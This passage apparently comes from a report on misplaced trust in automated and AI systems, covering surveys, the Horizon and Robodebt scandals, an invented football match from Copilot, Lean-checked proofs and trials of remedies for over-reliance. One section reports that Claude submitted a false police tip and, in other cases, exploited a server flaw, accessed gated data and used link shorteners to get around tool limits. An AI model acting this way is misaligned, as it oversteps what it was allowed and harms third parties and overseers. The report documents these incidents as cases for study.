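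Fear also doesn't measure the crash rate people expect, since many people who know that flying is safer than driving are still afraid to fly. If people fear being killed, 25.3 million miles is too few to show that the fear is misplaced. US roads have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would usually cover that distance without a death too. To measure trust properly, AAA could ask people in a city with Waymo taxis how many injury claims they expect per million miles, for Waymo and for human drivers.

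People who own cars with partial automation, by contrast, seem to trust it too much. These systems steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, surveyed about 600 regular users. About 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as self-driving, as did 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

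This is better evidence of over-trust than AAA's survey is of under-trust, because the question named a system the driver used and none of the three could drive safely without supervision. It still relies on what drivers said rather than how they drove, and the systems have changed since. Product names may explain some of the difference between brands, and some regulators restrict how companies market these systems.

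AAA surveyed drivers in general, while Mueller and colleagues surveyed people who had a system and used it regularly, so the two results don't conflict. They show that a single national figure for trust in self-driving cars would be misleading, because if the frightened majority and the overconfident owners answered the same vague question, their errors would partly cancel out.

### Voting information

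AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults in late September, before the midterm elections. About 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. In November, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated.

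These two figures concern different tasks. A chatbot can describe a candidate's tax policy well and still give the wrong registration deadline. AP-NORC asked separately about logistics and found that far fewer people had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn how to vote (12%) or how to register (10%). Those figures are better suited to comparison with the test.

Even so, multiplying 12% by 14% would not give the share of adults whom chatbots misled. The 12% includes people who only planned to ask, and some who asked will have checked the answer on an official website. But the 14% is a rate per answer, and a voter may ask several questions. If errors were independent, someone who asked five questions would have a 53% chance of getting at least one wrong or outdated answer.

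More fundamentally, AP-NORC measured use, not trust. A person might ask a chatbot for a deadline to get a rough idea of the date, while expecting the answer to be wrong a third of the time. Another might avoid chatbots because they have voted at the same school for thirty years and have no questions.

The error rate also depends heavily on the chatbot. In the test NPR reported, it was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

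de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, describe a more detailed test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, with web search switched on. They compiled correct answers from official sources beforehand, and seven analysts graded the responses with help from a language model.

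In English, 71% of the responses were accurate and complete. Another 12% were inaccurate or outdated, including two in which Meta's Muse Spark got the date of the election wrong, and about 16% were incomplete. De la Fuente and colleagues count only the 12% as capable of seriously misleading voters. But their grading rules define an incomplete response as one that could lead a voter who followed it to miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away at the polls. For someone who relies on the answer alone, the failure rate is therefore closer to 29%.

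Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a higher rate from the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots about news topics, including elections.

| Test | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | Voting logistics | Wrong or outdated | 14% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting in ten states, in English | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
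| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting in ten states, in English | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |

A voter who expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time trusts it too little by the standards in the top two rows and too much by those in the bottom two. Survey writers therefore have to tell people what counts as a right answer.

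The ten-state test also shows why researchers need to compare groups. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, while four of the other models scored between 61% and 66%. The 29% failure rate weights the six models equally, but voters don't use them equally. If 70% of questions went to GPT-5.5, 20% to Gemini and the rest to the other four models in equal shares, the failure rate would be about 14%. In Spanish, 55% of responses were accurate and complete. If English and Spanish speakers both expected 75% and used the models equally, English speakers would over-trust them by 4 percentage points and Spanish speakers by 20.

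These rates may be higher than a typical voter would face, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. Small differences between models mean little, because the researchers asked each question only once per model and language and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces.

An error rate alone isn't enough to decide whether voters should use chatbots less, because they would have to get the information somewhere else. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that around one in eight voters in the 2024 UK election had used chatbots for political information. In its study, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. This is more reassuring about general political knowledge than about voting deadlines. *AI and Elections*, from the States United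 Democracy Center, explains that US voting rules differ between states and thousands of local jurisdictions, so an answer that is right for one county may be wrong for the next. Voters can also easily check a deadline on a reliable official website, while most political questions have no equivalent source.

AP-NORC could measure trust by also asking people which chatbot they had used for voting logistics, how many of 100 such answers they would expect to be correct and complete, and whether they had checked the answer elsewhere. Another team could then test those chatbots on the same kinds of question in the same week. About 257 people in the September poll were in the 12%. If their expectations had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average would have a margin of error of about 3 points. That would be precise enough to find a 10-point gap between expected and measured reliability for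 the whole group, but not to compare the users of each chatbot.

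## Cases of institutions that relied on automated work

An inquiry into a single failure can trace one institution's trust in one system over many years. It can also find out what staff knew at the time, which surveys and usage logs rarely capture. In Britain, the chair of a statutory inquiry can compel witnesses to give evidence and supply documents (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

Two of the best-documented cases are Britain's Horizon, which was accounting software, and Australia's Robodebt, which mostly matched records and did simple division. Neither involved modern AI, but both show how an institution can keep defending a system against contrary evidence, whatever technology the system uses.

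### Horizon

Around September 1999, the Post Office began moving its branches' accounts onto Horizon, a system supplied by what is now Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the postmaster who ran the branch responsible for it.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found (*Introduction*, 2025) that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that weren't real, and that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew this or should have known it. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for practically the whole life of the system. The version that replaced it in 2010 had similar faults.

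Postmasters bore most of the loss when Horizon was wrong, so they had the strongest reason to check it. They were also the least able to, because they could see that the cash didn't match the amount on the screen but couldn't examine the code. Fujitsu could investigate errors in the software, and the Post Office could have asked it to do so before accusing anyone, but the Post Office had less reason to because it bore less of the loss. Huang and colleagues model the same split, on a much smaller scale, between those who can check a system and those who lose when it is wrong.

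Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales using data from its Horizon accounting software. The Independent reported around 1,000 wrongful convictions in *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Thousands more people were held responsible for losses that did not exist. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office has since reported paying over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people.

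Horizon could have been right nearly all the time and still have produced many false accusations. Suppose 14,000 branches each balance their accounts once a week, and the software reports a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It would be 99.99% reliable but produce about 73 false shortfalls a year. To judge whether a particular shortfall was theft, an investigator would also need to know how often postmasters steal. If theft is rarer than software errors, most reported shortfalls are errors.

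Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived, and their complaints grew louder over the years. The convictions rested on Horizon's data, so they were not independent evidence that the system worked, even if each one could have seemed to confirm it. Repayments were not independent evidence either, since a postmaster might pay to keep the branch or avoid prosecution.

The error became fully public only after about 555 claimants took the Post Office to court. In his 2019 judgment, twenty years after Horizon's launch, Mr Justice Fraser called the Post Office's insistence that the system was robust "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". In mid-2026 a police investigation was still waiting for the rest of the Inquiry's findings before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

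### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency used an automated system called Robodebt to find people who had received too much in benefits. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual income. When people did not provide details of their pay, the system divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

Someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, has an annual income of A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The person truthfully reports no income while on benefits, but the calculation implies A$1,000 of undeclared earnings in each of those 13 fortnights.

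The weakness of income averaging in the Robodebt scheme was foreseeable without a trial. Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but people who claim benefits for part of a year often do so because their income has changed, so the method was least reliable for many of the people it was applied to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its 2023 report that lawyers in the responsible department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way would not be lawful without new legislation.

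Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under the scheme, the people accused had to do that work, and they might have to find payslips from years earlier. Removing the human check let the agency increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In its 2021 judgment on a class action, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.7 billion or more.

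Here too, there was early evidence against the scheme. From 2017, tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal, and the rulings did not bind it in other cases, so it kept issuing debts. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated it to zero before a judge could rule on the method. The government did not concede that averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

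The agency avoided a binding test of its method by settling or abandoning the disputes it might lose. Its record of debts collected could still look good, because false debts that people paid without objecting counted as successes. The logs of AI agents have the same weakness, since users don't object to false reports they believe.

### Contracts for veterans' care

In early 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, was looking for contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer on the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, built a tool that used a language model to find them. It labelled contracts "munchable" if it classed them as unnecessary to the VA. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts, and published its findings in June 2025 as *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans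 Affairs Contracts*.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each, perhaps about 7% of a 50-page contract. It also valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who compared a few of those figures with the contracts could have found the mistake in minutes.

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said that VA staff checked the list of flagged contracts, and the VA said that its employees made the final decisions. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

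This is strong evidence that the tool was unreliable and weaker evidence that the VA over-trusted it. The reviewers may have rejected most of its bad suggestions, and some cancellations may have been sensible or already planned. Measuring over-reliance would require knowing how many wrongly flagged contracts the reviewers saw and how many of those they cancelled. A tool like this can also influence reviewers who disagree with many of its labels, because its flags determine which contracts they have to defend.

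### A match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. The committee had relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

The false fixture came from Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant to which an officer had delegated a very small task. Checking a list of past results would have exposed the error in a minute. By 2025 it was well known that such assistants could invent facts, but readers of the official document that included the match had no reason to suspect that it came from an AI system or that nobody had checked it.

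Members of Parliament questioned the force about the match. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them that the force had not used AI and that the error came from a web search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying he had since learned that Copilot was involved. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

The police inspectorate found several inaccuracies in the force's case for the ban besides the match that AI invented. It attributed them to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing conclusion. The force was less likely to check an invented match that suited its argument. It also had no record showing its chief where the claim came from, information needed to judge how far to trust it.

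### Claude's false police tip

In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and then carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in the site's tip form with an invented sighting that began, "I may have information regarding this case."

Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal details or sending anything that could do damage. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. On most pages, submitting a form would be harmless, as with a shop's search box. But because the webpages were chosen at random, nobody could tell in advance which forms would affect someone.

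The police tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. The tip seems different, because the model had met no obstacle and did roughly what its instructions allowed.

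Anthropic had a transcript of everything the model did, so it could have found the tip at any time. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic started a large review of transcripts that same month, but looked first at cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off. It reached tests with internet access later.

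| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Nearly nine tenths of the time it took for them to hear about it had passed when someone at Anthropic first noticed. A complete log allows an institution to discover an error only if a person or another program reads it. The police found the tip in their own records only once they knew to look. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. ABC News notes that officials did not explain why it went to spam, so it isn't clear whether a safeguard worked or the city was lucky.

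Unlike the Post Office, Anthropic looked for errors in its own system and published what it found. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring worked. But most of the facts, and the judgement that the impact was minimal, come only from Anthropic. Rijo points out that the company did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed, or the share of runs affected. Ten incidents in a thousand runs would justify much less trust than ten in ten million. In a test, the new monitoring blocked every case in the report, which is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

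### Proofs that a computer can check

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a theorem that had been an open problem since the late 1970s. Proving it was a large task, and a wrong proof could have misled a whole field. But mathematicians don't have to trust either company's model to accept the result. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

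The theorem concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. If the rows of a small grid are a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. These formulas differ only by a minus sign, but for a 50-by-50 grid, a computer can find the determinant in roughly 100,000 arithmetic steps, while the best known general methods for the permanent take more than ten quadrillion. According to the theorem, if a method uses only additions and multiplications, no fixed power of the grid's size will always be enough steps to compute the permanent.

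To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. Every step has to apply a permitted rule to a definition, an axiom or something already proved. A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step fails. This check is the same however the author found the proof. Lean lets authors leave a placeholder where a step is missing, but it can list everything a proof assumes, so a reader can see whether any gaps remain.

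Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to judge whether that statement says what they mean, and a small change in wording can make a theorem worthless:

- **What the theorem should say:** for every polynomial limit on the number of steps, there is a grid size at which the permanent needs more steps than the limit allows.
- **A worthless version:** for every grid size above one, there is a polynomial limit that the permanent exceeds.

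The second statement is trivially true, because the limit can be a single step. Lean would accept a correct proof of either. The definitions need the same scrutiny, since defining a "method" as something that can add but not multiply would make the theorem easy to prove and useless. An expert therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which together are usually much shorter than the proof, but can leave checking the proof's steps to Lean.

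This check takes few resources and catches almost every invalid proof. It also happens before anyone acts on the result, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. By contrast, when a reviewer finds a false police tip in a transcript, the police have already received it.

Lean checks a proof separately from the system that wrote it. The Horizon prosecutions mainly lacked a separate check of this kind. The Post Office used Horizon's data to show that money was missing, and relied on its own assurance that the data were right. People who accept a Lean proof still have to trust the kernel and the computer running it, but the kernel is small, it does the same job for every theorem, and other programs can recheck its work.

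The manager in the payments review from the earlier sections can't use this method in full, because she or he would need a formal statement of what "ready" means, covering refunds, permissions, the bank's connection and everything else that might go wrong. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of VP ≠ VNP decades before anyone proved it.

### Papers that their authors may not understand

A proof can be correct without anyone understanding why it works. After OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied it closely with several colleagues, using GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson wrote in *Podcast about the Topic* that she probably came to understand it as well as anyone. She then explained it to other researchers in whiteboard talks. Checking a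 proof in Lean does not replace this kind of work.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because many authors may not do the work of understanding the problems they write about. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them or the reasons for studying them. The organisers worry about the number and quality of papers, and about talks by authors who can't answer basic questions.

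The new rules limit each author to five submissions and make the papers and their authors' names public. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but must disclose it. All listed authors must be human and are responsible for the contents. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a video can't correct an error or supply a missing proof, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

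That last rule makes sense only because STOC considers more than correctness, since a result is just as true if its author can't explain it. Researchers also go to STOC to learn from each other, and an author who doesn't understand a paper can't tell them why it matters or what to try next. The drawback is that reviewers could reject an important and correct proof because its author speaks badly.

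A video is also an imperfect test of understanding. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, so a determined author could rehearse an explanation written by the same system that wrote the proof. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but asking them would take far more of the reviewers' time. An author who understands a proof may still miss a mistake in it. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a designer who couldn't explain a prediction model missed its central flaw, but so did four experts in data science.

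Submissions have exceeded the organisers' forecast despite the limit. The two previous conferences received about 800 papers each, and the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list has 1,665. If every paper has a video of the required length, watching them all once would take 555 to 833 hours. The organisers call the rules experiments, and they don't plan to tell authors which papers are accepted until February 2027.

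### Failures get inquiries

These cases are a poor guide to how often institutions trust automated systems too much. People investigate a system after something has gone badly wrong, so a collection of inquiries consists almost entirely of failures and omits, for example, payroll software that has paid everyone correctly for twenty years. The failure of Horizon led to an inquiry that had held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses and reviewed over 270,000 documents by July 2025, according to HJA's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*.

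The selection also affects which failures become known. The football match that Copilot invented came to light because a ban on supporters had become a national controversy. An MP might never ask about the same kind of error in a routine police report.

Inquiries can also make warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Postmasters who complained about Horizon were right, but people also complain about accurate systems. Working out how seriously an institution should take complaints would require comparing faulty systems with sound ones that drew similar complaints. Ignored complaints alone are therefore weaker evidence of over-trust than they may seem in hindsight. This doesn't excuse the Post Office, because some of its own staff knew about the errors.

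Reported successes can also be a selective sample, because AI companies announce the famous problems their models solve and rarely list the ones they fail to solve. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is therefore weak evidence that a model will solve the next problem someone gives it. Unreported failures don't cast doubt on the proof itself, though, because Lean checked it directly.

Losses from trusting a system too little are the hardest to find. Suppose an AI system would catch 30 cancers a year that a hospital's doctors miss, but would lead them to miss five that they now catch. If the hospital adopts the system, the five patients harmed each year may be able to show that it harmed them. If the hospital refuses, the 30 patients diagnosed late each year can't know that the system would have helped them, so a count of documented harm would leave them out.

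People notice such losses mainly when they end in disaster. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft and tells each crew whether to climb or descend. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

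Germany's air accident investigators published their report on the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision in 2004. The automatic collision-avoidance instructions were right, and following them would probably have prevented the collision. The air traffic controller noticed the danger late, while handling two workstations alone with part of his equipment down for maintenance. The crew that received contradictory instructions from the controller and the automatic system knew none of this, and had under a minute to choose between them.

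This was disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, though it doesn't prove that the pilots distrusted TCAS. The investigators found that the official guidance on TCAS was incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew may have believed that a controller's instruction took priority. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines planes had nearly collided when one crew also followed a controller instead of TCAS. Both planes landed. The international rules did not clearly give TCAS priority until after the crash at Überlingen.

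## Trials of ways to correct misplaced trust

The Post Office trusted Horizon too much, while the pilots at Überlingen would probably have survived if they had followed TCAS. More scepticism of machines might have helped at the Post Office but not at Überlingen. A useful trial of a remedy therefore measures both over-reliance (accepting wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting correct output). Most trials have tested people on short questions rather than delegated work.

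### Explanations

Designers hoped that people would catch more of an AI's mistakes if they could see its reasons. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer law-school admission questions. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the answer. On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People were right 89% of the time when they saw only its answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation.

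Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people rely on the AI more whether or not it was right, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Later experiments suggest that an explanation helps if it makes the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. Anyone can see whether a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, but to check a paragraph on why payments software is "ready", the reader would usually have to go back to the code. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, conclude from a review of experiments that links to sources work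 better than explanations because they make answers easier to check. But a link only helps readers catch a mistake if they open it, and the physicians described earlier accepted 65% of wrong answers that came with a citation.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a clearer record would help people check an agent's work. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent. They used a standard display of steps and screenshots for half of the answers, and a new display for the rest that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

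Participants identified wrong answers faster with the new display (in 230 seconds instead of 271) but no more often. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they made this mistake, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6). One possible reason is that the new display put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent's record listed as met, even when the record was wrong. Twelve people are too few to measure these effects precisely, but the result is a reason not to assume that a tidier report makes an agent's work easier to judge.

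### Making people think before they accept

A forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

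Forcing cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups found the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 56% without forcing and 57% with it. Forcing helped on the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong, but the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%, so forcing probably also increased under-reliance. Participants found the system more complex with forcing, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most clearly.

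Results since then have varied. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists forcing among the few remedies with positive results. But *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the AI's influence on biased decisions.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing questions on tasks closer to delegated work. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks and planted a mistake, such as a missing step, in three of the tasks. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

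The assumptions group had the lowest over-reliance and the lowest under-reliance. Its over-reliance was significantly lower than the "what if" group's, but not significantly lower than that of people who answered no questions. The experiment therefore supports choosing assumptions questions over "what if" questions, but is only weak evidence that either kind is better than no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to which questions worked better.

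### Warnings and displayed uncertainty

Warnings are very easy to add, which partly explains why most chatbots have one. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered law-school admission questions, saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice was wrong about half the time. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice, another saw highlights on words the model had assigned a low probability, and a third saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's.

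| Form of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer implied | 37% | 42% |

Only the reminder seemed to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, and its effect on under-reliance was small enough to be chance. Highlighting and implied answers reduced over-reliance more but probably increased under-reliance, though those increases could also be chance. None of the three significantly changed people's final accuracy. The reminder added little time, while people spent much longer on implied answers. When participants instead estimated the number of objects in a photograph, no version clearly improved their choice of when to follow the advice.

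The reminder may work less well once people get used to it. Nobody had time to do so in that trial, because each person answered only two law-school questions. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, told some of their 131 participants at the start to remain sceptical and review every piece of advice, then had them classify images over a much longer session. People who got this instruction switched to wrong advice 34% of the time, compared with 35% for those who didn't. A finer analysis found that the instruction slightly reduced the benefit people got from correct advice. Any reduction in over-reliance was therefore small and came with an increase in under-reliance.

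Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. A warning that an AI can make mistakes applies to every answer, so it can't help anyone decide which answer to check. Displaying uncertainty could help people decide, but only if the uncertainty is lower for right answers than for wrong ones. The highlights in Bo and colleagues' experiment marked words to which the model had assigned low probability, but a model can assign low probability to its wording even when its conclusion is right.

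### Help that adapts to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to correct over-reliance and under-reliance on AI only when each was likely. An AI advised people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. After each question or case, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

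The researchers then had the assistant argue for its answer when trust was below 5 and give reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. In a test with a real language model and science questions, under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%. This is the most encouraging result of these remedies because both errors fell. Giving the same explanations all the time worked less well. A forced ten-second pause at high trust also reduced over-reliance, but a false message at low trust that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

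Each group had only 20 or 30 people. The help may also change whose trust becomes extreme, so comparing moments of extreme trust can mislead. The method also needs information that real users rarely supply. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour, but their methods were poor at detecting both high and low trust. High trust can also be justified. If an assistant is right 99% of the time, arguing against its own advice whenever someone rates their trust in it 9 out of 10 could make that person's decisions worse.

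### Remedies for large delegated tasks

None of these trials involved work on the scale of the payments review. Researchers have tested parts of some remedies that might suit such work, while others are still proposals.

**Track records by type of task.** A manager who could see the assistant's measured reliability on each of the ten jobs in the earlier table would know which jobs need checking. Cabrera and colleagues tested a simpler form of this, in an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues. Descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people spot errors and rely on it appropriately in three domains. However, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) mentions an exercise meant to expose a model's weaknesses that just made people rely on it less.

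Showing success rates for an agent's long tasks is still a proposal. Thirty trials of each job would be enough to tell a job with a 50% success rate from one with a 98% rate. But confirming that a job exceeds the 95.2% the whole review needs would take 62 trials without a failure.

**Splitting work into checkable parts**

Reviewers who see only a finished product may know that something is wrong but not where. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a study in which people gave a coding agent feedback only on its visible output, and the agent never fully completed a task. Many faults in the code could produce the same visible symptom. *AI Watchdog* reports that splitting data analysis into editable goals and assumptions helped people verify and steer the results.

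Splitting a question into smaller ones can also lose some of the AI's benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared showing people a model's top two answers with having them work through smaller questions without seeing its answers. People who saw the answers did much better than unaided people when the model was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong, a sign of over-reliance. People given the smaller questions didn't show this pattern, but when the model was right, they scored 25 percentage points lower than those who saw its answers and about 8 points lower than unaided people.

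Checking each part takes time as well. *Waypoint* (2026), on supervising coding agents, cites a study in which verification took 22.4% of the session. Nobody has shown that splitting a project lasting days makes people's trust in the result more accurate. Checking the parts separately can also miss faults between them. For example, the refund code and the accounts code may each pass a check even though one counts in dollars and the other in cents.

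**Auditing a random sample.** Suppose an agent has processed 1,000 invoices and a person checks 30 at random. If k are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is the number of ways to choose 30 from the 1,000 − k correct invoices, divided by the number of ways to choose 30 from all 1,000.

| Invoices that are wrong | Chance of at least one in the sample | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
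| 10 (1%) | 26% | 74% |
| 50 (5%) | 79% | 21% |
| 100 (10%) | 96% | 4% |

A clean sample is strong evidence that the error rate is below 10%, but only weak evidence that it is below 1%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 1% of the invoices are wrong, the person would have to check about 258 of them. These figures also assume that the person recognises every error. If the person catches only 60% of them, as the developer did in the earlier example, the chance of finding one at a 5% error rate falls from 79% to about 60%.

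Sampling can estimate how common errors are, but it will probably miss a rare, disastrous one. If one invoice in the 1,000 would bankrupt the company, a sample of 30 has a 3% chance of including it. The company should check all of the largest invoices and sample the rest. Sampling is also less suited to the payments review, because a reviewer who samples 30 of the code's functions may never look at the one that charges customers twice. Whether regular audits would bring people's trust in agents closer to the agents' reliability remains untested.

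**Widening permission in stages.** Suppose each correct payment by an agent saves $5 of staff time and each wrong one loses the full amount. To save money overall, the agent has to be right more than 95.2% of the time on $100 invoices and more than 99.5% of the time on $1,000 ones. A company could approve every payment until the agent had prepared 62 in a row correctly, then let it pay up to $100 alone, and raise the limit to $1,000 after 601 in a row. By the earlier formula, an agent less reliable than a stage requires would have at most a 5% chance of reaching it.

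This is also a proposal. Users already widen agents' permissions informally as they gain experience, but here the limit would depend on measured results for the same kind of task. The count should restart when the developer replaces the underlying model, and the audits should continue after each promotion. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment followed many wrong suggestions after a run of ten correct ones, and a staged system could create the same false confidence.

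### Whether working with agents weakens oversight

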